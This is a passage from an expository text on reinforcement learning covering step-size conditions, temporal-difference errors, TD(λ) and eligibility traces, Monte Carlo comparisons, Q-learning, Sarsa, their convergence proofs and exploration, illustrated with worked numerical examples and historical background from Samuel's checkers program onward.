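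Other schedules work too. Sutton and Barto give two standard conditions from the theory of stochastic approximation, the study of algorithms that correct themselves from noisy measurements:

α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … = ∞

α(1)² + α(2)² + α(3)² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the estimate move far enough in total to recover from any starting point. Steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on violate it. On average they close only half the initial gap, so an estimate for Invest that starts at 2 will on average never get past 3.75, however many visits there are. The second condition limits the total variance that the noise can contribute. A constant step violates it because every visit adds as much noise as the last. A step of 1/n satisfies both conditions.

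When the agent bootstraps, a plain average gives the early targets, which contain poor estimates of the successor values, as much weight as the later ones. A step that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/n^0.7, also satisfies both conditions and gives the early targets less weight.

Sutton and Barto report that people seldom use schedules that meet the conditions, because they tend to converge slowly or need a lot of tuning. A constant step also adapts faster if the environment changes. Suppose the agent has invested 1,000 times when an unexpected tax halves the proceeds of selling, which lowers the value of Invest from 5.5 to 3.25. Even if the agent corrects its estimate for Good at once, a plain average needs another 1,000 visits to get halfway to the new value of Invest, while a constant step of 0.1 needs seven.

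### What is proved for a fixed policy

The argument for convergence builds on the shrinkage that gives the Bellman equation a single solution. If the largest error in a table is d, the average targets are wrong by at most βd. An update gives the old estimate a weight of 1 − α and the target a weight of α, so if the agent could update every entry at once using its average δ, the largest error would fall to at most (1 − α + αβ)d, which is 0.99d when α = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

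Real updates change one entry at a time and use a single random successor. Sutton nevertheless proved that the expected estimates converge to the true values for a fixed policy in a process that is certain to end. This holds from any initial estimates, provided the constant step is small enough and the agent makes its updates after each complete sequence. The proof covers only the expected estimates, and Sutton points out that the estimates themselves keep varying around the true values.

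Sutton conjectured that a suitably shrinking step size would remove this variation. According to Sutton and Barto, Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates themselves converge with probability 1, and two other groups generalised the result in 1994 using the theory of stochastic approximation. For the estimates to converge, the step sizes must satisfy the two conditions and the agent must keep returning to every state.

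These theorems also cover Sarsa under a fixed policy, because a sequence of state–action pairs is a Markov process, just as a sequence of states is. However, an action that the policy never takes gets no updates, so its entry keeps its initial value. These results all assume a separate table entry for each state or state–action pair. They establish what values the estimates converge to, but don't guarantee how quickly.

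### Quantities that resemble δ

The Bellman residual is the average of δ over all the successors that could have followed. When the estimate for Invest is 2 and the successor values are right, the residual is 3.5, but the agent observes an error of either 8 or −1. An agent without a model can only estimate the residual by averaging many errors while it holds the table fixed.

An action's estimate can be wrong even when its residual is zero. With Good at 4 and Invest at 2.8, the residual for Invest is zero, yet the estimate is 2.7 too low. The error shows up in the residual for Sell, where the utility is 10 and the estimate is 4. A residual measures whether neighbouring estimates are consistent with each other and with the flow utility, so the whole table is guaranteed to be right only when every residual is zero.

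The error against the final outcome is the return minus the estimate. It differs from δ because it includes everything that happens after the next state. The two are closely related, since the outcome error is a discounted sum of temporal-difference errors:

G(t) − Q(t) = δ(t) + β δ(t+1) + β² δ(t+2) + …

where Q(t) is the estimate for the action taken at time t. Suppose the estimates are 2 for Invest and 7 for Sell, and the agent invests, reaches Good and sells. The first δ is 1 + 6.3 − 2 = 5.3 and the second is 10 − 7 = 3. Their discounted sum is 5.3 + 2.7 = 8, and the return of 10 also exceeds the estimate of 2 by 8. The later estimates cancel out, so it does not matter that 7 was wrong. The equation is exact only if the agent leaves its estimates unchanged until the end.

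Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a drive home. A driver leaving the office expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Rain raises the expected total to 40, a clear highway lowers it to 35, and a slow truck raises it to 40 and then 43, which is how long the trip takes. The errors are 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0 minutes, and they add up to the 13 minutes by which the first estimate was wrong. Each error belongs to a particular stage of the journey, and only the first, the 10 minutes added when the driver reaches the car and finds rain, corrects the estimate made at the office.

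The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state, Q(s,a) − V(s). It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. The version of δ that uses state values, u + βV(s') − V(s), estimates this advantage. If V is correct, the average of u + βV(s') after action a is Q(s,a), so the average δ is the advantage of a.

For an agent that chooses by coin toss in both Start and Good, V(Start) is 4.575, halfway between 5 for Cash and 4.15 for Invest. Taking the cash gives a δ of 0.425. Investing gives a δ of 2.725 if it leads to Good and −3.575 if it leads to Bad, an average of −0.425. The advantage is therefore 0.425 for Cash and −0.425 for Invest, and the two cancel because the coin picks each action half the time.

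If the agent wrongly valued Good at 10 for this policy, the average δ for investing would be 0.925, and Invest would look better than Cash. An error in V(Start) alone would matter less because it would shift δ by the same amount for both actions.

By contrast, the δ that uses action values averages zero for every action once the table is right, so the agent has to rank actions by comparing their entries in the table instead. Actor–critic methods use the state-value version because they keep a separate record of how often to choose each action. A positive δ makes the action just taken more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

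### From Samuel's checkers program to Sutton's theorem

An animal that has learned to associate a sound with food will also learn to do things that produce the sound. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement, and they had the idea before anyone wrote temporal-difference learning as an algorithm. The estimate V(s') has a similar role in δ, because reaching a state with a high value raises δ before any payoff arrives. Neuroscientists later noticed that δ closely resembles the activity of the brain's dopamine neurons.

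The first program to use a temporal difference played checkers. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of play. The program scored a position by adding up weighted features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. After each side had moved, it looked ahead from the new position, assuming best play by both sides, and compared the resulting score with its score for the earlier position. Samuel called the difference "delta", and the program adjusted its weights to reduce it.

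The program adjusted each score to match the ones that followed, but it had no counterpart to the utility at the end of a game, so nothing tied the score of a final position to winning or losing. As Samuel recognised, a function that gave every position the same score would have needed no correction, because delta would always have been zero. This is an extreme form of the ambiguity of levels that arises without discounting. Samuel fixed the weight on the number of pieces to discourage such solutions, but the other weights could still cancel its effect.

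During long sessions of play against itself, the program sometimes got worse. Samuel would then set its largest weight to zero, and it would start improving again. He thought this freed the program from a local optimum, but Sutton suggests that the program may instead have been stuck with scores that agreed with one another and had little to do with winning. In 1988 Sutton wrote that the program came to rival human masters, but the later textbook by Sutton and Barto says that good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable" and that even the improved 1967 version fell short of master level.

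Ian Witten added the missing utility in a 1977 paper on adaptive controllers for Markov decision processes. Sutton credits Witten with first proposing to update a prediction of a discounted sum by the discrepancy u + βV(s') − V(s), and Sutton and Barto consider the paper the earliest publication of a temporal-difference learning rule. Witten also sketched a proof of convergence, but it left out many steps, and Sutton concluded that the theorem was apparently false. Sutton and Barto only came across the paper in 1981, while finishing their own actor–critic method, which they applied to balancing a pole on a moving cart.

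John Holland's "bucket brigade", which he set out fully in 1986, passed credit backwards in much the same way. Rules in a computer program bid for the right to act. A winning rule gave up strength equal to its bid and gained the bids of the rules it triggered, and the last rule in a chain received a payoff from the environment. Strength therefore moved back along the chain one rule at a time, as value does in the chain of n states.

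In all these systems, the learning rule was part of a larger program that also chose actions, which made it hard to tell why the rule worked or whether it was guaranteed to. Sutton's 1988 paper separated the rule from the choice of actions and treated temporal differences as a general way to predict any outcome, from the weather to the result of a game. This simplification made the convergence theorem possible. The theorem applies to the values of whatever policy generates the data. A year later, Watkins's thesis introduced a rule for learning the values of the best policy while the agent follows a different one.

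## Learning from the next estimate compared with waiting for the full outcome

An agent can also learn action values without bootstrapping. It waits until the process has ended, adds up the discounted utilities that followed an action, and moves its estimate towards that return:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [G − Q(s,a)]

Monte Carlo learning waits for the full outcome and uses the observed return as its target. Q(s,a) is by definition the average return after taking action a in state s, so the target is right on average even if every other estimate in the table is wrong.

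The Monte Carlo error, G − Q(s,a), is the error against the final outcome, which equals the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors from that moment on. Adding and subtracting βQ(t+1), the discounted estimate for the next action, shows why:

G(t) − Q(t) = [u(t) + β Q(t+1) − Q(t)] + β [G(t+1) − Q(t+1)]

The first bracket is δ(t). The second is the Monte Carlo error one period later, which splits in the same way, and so on until the process ends. A one-step method corrects Q(t) using only the first term of the resulting sum, while Monte Carlo learning uses every term.

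The later terms in a full return add randomness from later steps. Suppose the agent in the running example invests, then tosses a coin if it reaches Good. Its return is 10, 4.6 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The average is 4.15, which is the correct value, and the variance is 13.57. If the agent already knows that Good is worth 7 under this policy, its one-step target is either 7.3 or 1. The average is still 4.15, but the variance is 9.92. The difference of 3.65 comes from the coin toss in Good.

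*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the choice between the two methods as a tradeoff between bias and variance. The return is unbiased but noisy because it sums random utilities over the whole path. The one-step target depends on only one random utility and one random transition, but it includes any error in the estimated value of the next state.

### Targets between the two

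The agent can also collect utility for n periods and then use its estimate for the state it has reached:

u(t) + β u(t+1) + … + βⁿ⁻¹ u(t+n−1) + βⁿ V(s(t+n))

If the process ends before n steps, the n-step target is the return. Otherwise, the target weights V by βⁿ, so the average target for each state is wrong by at most βⁿ times the largest error in V. With β = 0.9, that factor is 0.9 for one step, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten. Longer targets also carry a payoff back to earlier states in fewer passes. In a chain with a single payoff at the end, a three-step target changes the last three estimates on the first pass, while a one-step target changes only the last.

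Sutton and Barto compared different values of n on a random walk with 19 states, measuring the average error over the first 10 walks. Intermediate values gave smaller errors than either the one-step target or the full return.

TD(λ) averages the targets of all lengths. It gives the n-step target a weight of (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹, where λ is a number from 0 to 1, and when the process ends, the full return takes whatever weight remains. With λ = 0.5 the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step target, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo learning. If the agent leaves its table unchanged along the way, the difference between the averaged target and Q(t) is

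δ(t) + βλ δ(t+1) + (βλ)² δ(t+2) + …

This is the Monte Carlo sum with an extra factor of λ for each period of delay. With the earlier estimates of 2 for Invest and 7 for Sell, investing and then selling produced errors of 5.3 and 3. The correction to Invest is therefore α times 5.3 when λ is 0, α times 6.65 when λ is 0.5, and α times 8 when λ is 1.

An agent that calculated these targets directly would have to wait for the later errors. Eligibility traces let it make the corrections as it goes. The agent keeps a number e(s,a) for every state and action, starting at zero. Each period it multiplies all these traces by βλ and adds 1 to the trace of the action it has just taken. Once it has observed δ, it updates the whole table:

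Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α δ e(s,a)

For example, if all the estimates start at zero and α = 0.1, investing gives a δ of 1 and raises the estimate for Invest to 0.1. Selling then gives a δ of 10. With λ = 0, this changes only the estimate for Sell. With λ = 0.5, the trace for Invest has decayed to 0.45, so the estimate for Invest rises by another 0.45, to 0.55. With λ = 1, the trace is 0.9 and the estimate rises to 1, which is a tenth of the return of 10, exactly as in Monte Carlo learning.

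Sutton proved that this equivalence holds in general when the agent applies its accumulated changes at the end of each sequence. The version with traces is easier to compute, because the agent does not have to store the sequence and do all the work at the end. If the longest sequence has M steps, traces often need only about 1/M as much memory and peak computing speed.

### Sutton's random-walk experiment

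Sutton tested TD(λ) on the five-state random walk. The value of a state is the probability of leaving on the right, which is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 for the states from left to right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and tested λ at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The error for each training set was the root mean square difference between the five estimates and the true probabilities.

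In the first experiment, the learner went through the same 10 walks repeatedly, changing its estimates only after each complete pass, until the estimates settled. The average error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. The original article printed the figure showing these errors incorrectly, and a later *Erratum* shows errors ranging from about 0.19 to 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01. A learner that ignored the data and left every estimate at 0.5 would have an error of 0.24, so with only 10 walks, fitting the observed outcomes as closely as possible (λ = 1) was no better than not learning.

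In the second experiment, the learner saw each training set once and updated its estimates after every walk, starting from 0.5. Sutton tried a range of step sizes and compared the values of λ at the best step size for each. Monte Carlo learning was again the worst, but the best λ was now about 0.3, and the errors lay between 0.10 and 0.20. One-step learning was no longer the best because it carries information back slowly, which matters when the learner sees each walk only once. The starting value of 0.5 probably helped every method, since a single pass leaves the estimates close to their starting values.

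A student replication, *Reinforcement Learning (CS8803-O03)* (2015), found the same ordering under repeated presentation but smaller errors, between 0.10 and 0.17. On a single pass, its best λ was about 0.2. The replication attributes the differences to settings Sutton did not report and to the random choice of walks. Sutton's standard error was 0.01, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The ordering is therefore better established than the size of the errors.

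### Two answers from the same eight episodes

In the first experiment, the one-step estimates were closer to the true values than the Monte Carlo estimates, even though repeated Monte Carlo updates find the estimates with the smallest squared error on the returns in the training set.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with eight short episodes and no discounting. One episode starts in state A, moves to state B with a utility of 0, and then ends with another utility of 0. The other seven start in B and end immediately, six with a utility of 1 and one with a utility of 0. The learner has to estimate V(A) and V(B).

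Both methods set V(B) to 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward of 1. Monte Carlo learning sets V(A) to 0, because the only return from A was 0. One-step temporal-difference learning, repeated over the same data, instead sets V(A) to 3/4. Its estimates stop changing when the temporal-difference errors at each state add up to zero. The only error at A is 0 + V(B) − V(A), so V(A) must equal V(B).

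The Monte Carlo answer fits the data perfectly at A, while the one-step answer has a squared error of 9/16 there. But if B ends with a 1 three-quarters of the time, however the process got there, future episodes from A will too. Predicting 3/4 for those episodes would give an average squared error of 3/16, compared with 3/4 for predicting 0.

The same reasoning applies to any batch of data. When the errors at a state add up to zero, the estimate for that state equals the average of u + βV(s') over the recorded transitions. This is the Bellman equation with observed frequencies and averages in place of the transition probabilities and flow utilities. Those frequencies define the Markov model under which the recorded transitions are most probable. Sutton proved that one-step learning with repeated passes over the data converges to the values of this model. Monte Carlo learning converges to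 the average return from each state and does not use the fact that A led to B.

The one-step learner never has to build a model of the transitions between states. Sutton and Barto note that with n states, storing the transition probabilities can take on the order of n² memory, and solving for the values can take on the order of n³ computational steps. The one-step learner reaches the same answer with memory proportional to n, though it has to go through the data many times.

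### How shared states save data

In the eight episodes, the one-step learner improved its estimate for A by using seven visits to B that did not follow A. Sutton and Barto suggest an everyday example in which someone who has driven home from work for years moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. The driver already has good estimates from the highway onwards and needs to learn only the first part of the trip.

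Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much this sharing helps. Their leading example is a company that tests 100 designs for a web page. Each visitor sees a random design and either leaves or clicks through to a checkout page, where only a few complete the purchase. Monte Carlo learning estimates a design's value by the share of its own visitors who buy. The one-step method multiplies the design's click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates from everyone who reaches checkout through any of the 100 designs.

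Suppose each design gets 1,000 visitors, 5 per cent of them click, and 10 per cent of those buy. Each design produces about five sales, and the Monte Carlo estimate of 0.005 has a standard error of 0.0022. The one-step estimate uses about 50 clicks on that design and about 5,000 visits to the checkout page. Its standard error is 0.0007, so its mean squared error is about a tenth of the Monte Carlo estimate's.

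Cheikhi and Russo derive this ratio for any Markov process with finitely many states in which every path eventually ends. For a state s and a later state s', they calculate the share of all visits to s' that come after a visit to s. They then average these shares over the later states, including s itself, giving more weight to states that paths from s visit often and that add a lot of noise. This average is called the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. As the data grows, the ratio of the mean squared error of the one-step estimate after repeated passes to that of the Monte Carlo estimate approaches this coefficient. The coefficient cannot exceed 1, and it is about 0.10 for the web pages.

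In the running example, the coefficient for Invest is 1 because the agent can reach Good only by investing. The one-step target has a variance of 9.92, compared with 13.57 for Monte Carlo, which benefits an agent that already knows the value of Good. An agent that has to learn that value from the same investments gets identical estimates from the two methods. If nine out of ten visits to Good came by some other route, the coin toss would add only 0.36 to the variance instead of 3.65, and the total would be 10.29, which is 24 per cent below the Monte Carlo figure.

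The gain can be much larger for the difference between two values, which is what the agent needs to choose between actions. If two actions lead to a common state, the one-step method uses the same estimate of that state for both, and any error in it cancels when the agent compares them. Cheikhi and Russo prove that the one-step method's squared error for the difference depends on the trajectory crossing time, which is the expected number of steps until one path reaches a state the other has visited, when the randomness in the two paths is linked so that they meet as early as possible. The Monte Carlo error grows with the full length of the process.

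They checked this in a simulated process with up to 120 steps and five possible states at each step, using 2,000 paths. At 120 steps, the one-step method's mean squared error was about five times smaller than the Monte Carlo method's for the value of a state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two states. The Monte Carlo error in the difference grew in proportion to the length of the process, while the one-step error stayed the same.

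### When the advantage disappears

One-step learning has no advantage over waiting for the full outcome when paths never meet, because they have no data to share. Cheikhi and Russo simulated 20-step processes in which paths from different starting states stayed apart for a set number of steps before reaching a common state. The later the paths met, the smaller the advantage of one-step learning, and when they met only at the end, the two methods gave exactly the same estimates.

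Sharing does harm if the state leaves out relevant history. In the web-page example, a misleading design might attract many clicks from people who don't intend to buy. The purchase rate at checkout would then depend on the design, and the one-step method would overrate the misleading design. Sutton described the same danger in a board game, where a player usually loses from a certain position but always wins after reaching it from one particular earlier position.

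Suppose the eight episodes are followed by seven more that repeat the first, going from A to B and ending with 0. All eight visits to B from A have then ended with 0, while six of the seven episodes that started in B ended with 1. These results would be very unlikely if the route to B made no difference. The one-step learner still combines all 15 visits and values both A and B at 6/15, or 0.4. Monte Carlo learning also gives 0.4 for B, but it correctly gives 0 for A.

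Adding the missing history to the state, for example by treating the checkout page as a different state for each design, removes the bias. But it also removes the sharing, so the one-step estimates become the same as the Monte Carlo ones. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a learner should use data to decide how much of the past to keep.

Their results also assume that the learner has gone through a fixed set of data until its estimates settle. An agent that learns as it acts still carries errors from its initial estimates. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, study learning in rounds. In each round, the agent collects n new paths of k steps from every state and replaces each estimate with the average of its k-step targets. They restate a bound that Kearns and Singh proved for this setting in 2000. If the utilities and the initial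 errors are no larger than 1, then after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − p, the largest error is at most

(1 − βᵏᵀ)/(1 − β) × √(3 log(k/p)/n) + βᵏᵀ

The first term is the noise in the sampled utilities, and the second is what remains of the initial error. With β = 0.99, one-step updates take 69 rounds to halve the initial error, while 16-step updates take five. The initial error therefore lasts longer when the horizon is long, especially with short targets.

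A round of 16-step updates also uses 16 times as much data as a round of one-step updates. Sixteen rounds of one-step updates use the same amount of data and reduce the initial error by the same factor. Pan and Schölkopf prove that estimates from the shorter updates vary no more than those from the longer ones. Longer targets therefore have no advantage for a given amount of data in this setting, which assumes fresh data from every state in every round. But an agent following a single path updates only the states it passes through, so a longer target or a trace can help it, as in Sutton's second experiment.

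Pan and Schölkopf also show that the usual account of bias and variance is incomplete. Updates add noise even to perfect estimates, and later updates pass that noise on. They prove that after many rounds the variance of the one-step estimates is still no greater than that of Monte Carlo estimates based on n full returns, but it can be just as great. The one-step method does better when the paths from a state lead to several successors, because the errors in their estimates are partly independent and average out. If all the paths lead to the same successor, its error does not average out.

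Their simulations support this. In a loop of eight states with random utilities but fixed movement, targets of 4, 16 and 64 steps all had about the same final error as Monte Carlo learning. When the researchers gave the agent a 25 per cent chance of staying where it was at each step, the temporal-difference estimates became more accurate because the paths now ended in different states. Pan and Schölkopf caution that their proofs assume independent samples and may not apply to an agent that learns from one continuous path.

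When there are so many states that paths hardly ever cross, a neural network can still share experience between them by giving similar estimates to similar states, including ones it has never seen. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) studied this with an agent that moves boxes on a grid, where eight boxes on a five-by-five board already have more than a million arrangements. In one test, the agent trained on tasks where some boxes were already in place and then had to move all of them. Monte Carlo methods often handled the new task about as well as temporal-difference methods did. In another, the agent learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even temporal-difference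 methods could fail. Across the experiments, temporal-difference methods had a slight advantage, but enlarging the network made a bigger difference than the choice of method.

Waiting for the full outcome also has practical drawbacks. An agent in a process that never ends has no complete return to learn from, and even when an ending is possible, a bad policy may never reach it. A return also includes the effects of the agent's later actions. If the agent invests, reaches Good and then tries Wait to explore, its return is 4.6, although selling there would have brought the return to 10. Monte Carlo learning then lowers its estimate of Invest's value because of that exploratory choice. A one-step target can use the value of selling instead, whichever action the agent takes next.

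## Q-learning: estimating the best course of action while following another

Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy, even if the agent is following a different one. In *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins describes it as the simplest of a family of possible algorithms. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action. Each period, it goes through the five steps that Watkins and Dayan list:

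1. It observes the state s.
2. It chooses an action a and takes it.
3. It observes the successor state s'.
4. It receives the utility u.
5. It changes the entry for s and a, leaving the rest of the table alone:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [u + β max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in s', and it is zero if the process has ended. The second step does not specify how the agent chooses an action. A common method is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

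Because of the maximum, the agent values s' as if it will act as well as possible from there on, whatever it actually does next. Early in learning, the target can be wrong because the action with the highest estimate may not be the best one. But on average the target equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q*, with the current estimates in place of the true values. Only Q* solves that equation, so it is the only table that the updates leave unchanged on average.

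Suppose the agent in the running example already knows that Sell is worth 10 and Wait is worth 4, but tosses a coin to choose between them whenever it reaches Good. When it invests and reaches Good, its target for Invest is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, even if the coin then picks Wait. When it reaches Bad, the target is 1. The estimate for Invest therefore settles around 5.5, above the 5 for Cash. However, an agent that keeps tossing the coin earns only 4.15 on average by investing.

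Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it learns the values of one policy from actions chosen by another. Some off-policy methods have to reweight their data to allow for the difference between the two policies. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, explains that Q-learning does not have to because, once the agent has taken an action, the utility and the successor state have the same probabilities whichever policy chose it. The policy the agent follows affects only which entries it updates and how often.

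The agent can also learn from someone else's records or replay its own, since Watkins and Dayan's proof doesn't require each record to begin where the last one ended. If it replays a fixed set of records endlessly, with suitable step sizes, its estimates approach the optimal values of the model defined by the observed frequencies. When repeated one-step learning is used to evaluate a fixed policy, the estimates approach that policy's values in the same kind of model.

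### Sarsa and Expected Sarsa

Because Sarsa's target uses the action that the agent actually takes next, it learns the values of the policy that the agent is following, including any random exploration. With the coin-tossing agent, the methods give different answers:

| Method | Value used for Good | Estimate for Invest | Higher-ranked action in Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 10 or 4, depending on the coin | 4.15 | Cash |
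| Expected Sarsa | 7 | 4.15 | Cash |
| Q-learning | 10 | 5.5 | Invest |

Each of the three estimates is correct for the policy it refers to. An agent should invest if it can choose to sell, but take the cash if it can't stop tossing the coin.

Sutton and Barto point out that Expected Sarsa can also learn off-policy if the agent averages the action values using the probabilities of a policy other than the one it follows. If that other policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, the average equals that estimate and Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning.

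The difference between the Sarsa and Q-learning estimates shrinks as the agent explores less. Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent that prefers Sell picks Wait with probability ε/2, so Good is worth 10 − 3ε and Invest is worth 5.5 − 1.35ε. Sarsa ranks Cash first only if ε is above about 0.37. With ε = 0.1, its estimate for Invest is 5.365, and it ranks Invest first, as Q-learning does.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give a similar example with three states and deterministic transitions. With β = 0.9, the best action in one state is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. The best action leads to a state where a mistake loses a lot of reward, so if the agent explores half the time, the alternative becomes slightly better, at 58.8 against 58.6.

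### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto compare the methods on a grid where an agent must walk from a start to a goal, with a cliff along the direct route. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. There is no discounting, and the agent follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1.

Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff. This path is best for an agent that never moves at random, but this agent sometimes does. With four directions to choose from, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off the cliff at each step along the edge. A step normally has a utility of −1, and the risk of falling alone lowers the average along the edge by 2.5. Sarsa's estimates include these falls, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more utility per episode during learning.

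Sarsa's policy is better here because the agent keeps exploring, and its falls reduce its total reward. If the agent practised in a simulator and then stopped exploring, the path along the edge would be better. Sutton and Barto add that both methods converge to that path if the agent gradually reduces ε to zero.

Sutton and Barto also reproduce a comparison by van Seijen and colleagues (2009), who averaged 50,000 runs of 100 episodes each. Expected Sarsa did better than Sarsa and Q-learning at every step size, and did best with α = 1. Movement on the grid is deterministic, so once Expected Sarsa has averaged over the next action, its target has no noise left for a small step to smooth out. Sarsa needs a small step because with large steps its estimates diverged, and its average return over 100,000 episodes was lower than over the first 100.

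### The convergence theorem

Watkins's thesis contained only a sketch of a proof that Q-learning converges. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, wrote to Watkins to point out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two of them published a full proof in 1992. They showed that, in a process with finitely many states and actions and β below 1, every estimate converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1 under these conditions:

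- The agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The utilities are bounded.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum.

The theorem places no other restriction on how the agent chooses its actions.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one period of experience: the state, the action, the utility, the successor state and the step size. The newest card is on top, and the bottom card lists the initial estimates. A player who chooses action a in state s discards cards from the top until one shows s and a. The player then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on that card. On heads, the player receives the card's utility and moves to its successor state, keeping only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the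 card and continues the search. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate for that state and action, and the game ends.

Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 1/2. The agent invests and reaches Good, which raises its estimate for Invest to 0.5. It then sells, which raises its estimate for Sell to 5. In a new episode, it invests and reaches Good again. Its estimate for Invest moves halfway from 0.5 to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which gives 3.

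A player chooses Invest in the game with these three cards. On heads, the player receives 1 and arrives in Good with two cards left. Selling there pays 10 with probability 1/2, so it is worth 5, which makes heads worth 5.5 in total. On tails, the player goes down to the first card, which is worth 0.5 by the same reasoning. The average of 5.5 and 0.5 is 3, the same as the agent's estimate. Watkins and Dayan prove by induction that the table always contains the exact optimal values of the card game.

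The remaining step is to show that the game comes to resemble the real process. High in the deck, the game's expected utilities and transition probabilities are weighted averages of the recorded outcomes, and the step-size conditions ensure that these averages converge to the true values. A player who starts high enough is also very likely to make many moves before reaching the early cards, and by then discounting has made the remaining utilities negligible. The optimal values of the game therefore approach Q*.

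Later proofs rely instead on the contraction that gives the Bellman equation a single solution. Singh and colleagues use it to prove that both Q-learning and Sarsa converge.

### What fails without the conditions

If the agent stops trying an action, any error in its estimate for that action remains and can spread to the estimates for earlier states. For example, if an agent starts with an estimate of 20 for Sell and never sells, its estimate for Invest ends up at about 10. Watkins and Dayan note that no method could be guaranteed to find the best policy under a weaker condition on what the agent tries.

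As with a fixed policy, unsuitable step sizes leave the estimates short of their targets or fluctuating around them. Q-learning also updates toward the maximum of the estimated action values in the next state, which turns some of the fluctuation into a lasting upward bias.

Bounded utility keeps a single payoff from undoing what the agent has learned. Singh and colleagues use a weaker condition, that each utility has finite variance. With infinite variance, the estimates may never converge. For example, if the step size on the nth visit is 1/n^0.7, a payoff distribution with a heavy enough tail will keep producing payoffs larger than n^0.7, each of which moves the estimate by more than 1.

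The proof also requires the return to be bounded. Discounting ensures this, as does an ending that the agent cannot avoid. Suppose the agent always has a probability of at least p of finishing within the next m periods, whatever it does. If no utility is larger than R, the expected total is at most mR/p, and the theorem holds without discounting (β = 1).

Watkins showed in the thesis that Q-learning may also fail to converge when the agent does not keep a separate estimate for each pair of state and action.

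### Why the agent has to explore

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can stop learning almost at once. Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1 and the agent happens to take the cash first. The estimate for Cash rises to 0.5, so the agent never invests.

The ε-greedy rule prevents this, but exploration can still be very slow when a discovery requires several unusual choices in a row. Suppose the agent prefers Cash in Start and Wait in Good, and ε is 0.1. It invests in 5 per cent of episodes, reaches Good in half of those, and then sells 5 per cent of the time. It therefore sells about once every 800 episodes. If its estimate for Sell starts at zero, it must sell five times for that estimate to pass 4, which takes about 4,000 episodes on average. The estimate for Invest doesn't begin to reflect the value of selling until then.

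In softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature. If its estimates equal the true values and the temperature is 1, the agent chooses like the people in the discrete-choice example, investing about 62 per cent of the time and selling 99.75 per cent. At a temperature of 5, these figures are about 52 and 77 per cent. The agent experiments most between actions with similar estimates and seldom takes one with a much lower estimate, so it may take a very long time to correct an estimate that is much too low.

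Q-learning can converge to Q* while the agent explores at a constant rate, but Sarsa generally can't because its estimates account for the reward lost to exploring. Singh and colleagues proved that, under conditions like those for Q-learning, Sarsa's estimates converge to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action but becomes greedy in the limit. Setting ε to c/n on the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1, meets both requirements. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent makes infinitely many random choices. With ε = 1/n², the expected number of random choices in each state would be at most about 1.64, and exploration would eventually stop. For softmax choice, the temperature can fall roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of n.

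However, greedy agents sometimes do well in practice. Singh and colleagues mention the best backgammon program of the time and systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts, all of which learned without deliberate exploration. In backgammon, the dice already produce a wide variety of positions.

Another way to make a greedy agent explore is to start with estimates that are too high, so that each action turns out worse than estimated and the agent tries the others. Watkins uses a 500-by-500 grid with one target to show how hard it is to choose the starting estimates for an agent with ε = 0.1. If they are too low, value spreads back from the target slowly and unevenly, and the agent gets into the habit of following inferior paths. If they are too high, the agent explores so much that the approach becomes undesirable in larger problems. Watkins concludes that reinforcement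 learning is in a sense only half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, still commonly use the ε-greedy rule.

### Overestimation

Suppose three actions are each worth zero and the agent's estimates of them contain independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the expected value of the largest is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. With two actions it is about 0.56, and with ten it is about 1.54. The agent is more likely to select an action whose estimate is too high, so the selected estimate tends to exceed the action's true value.

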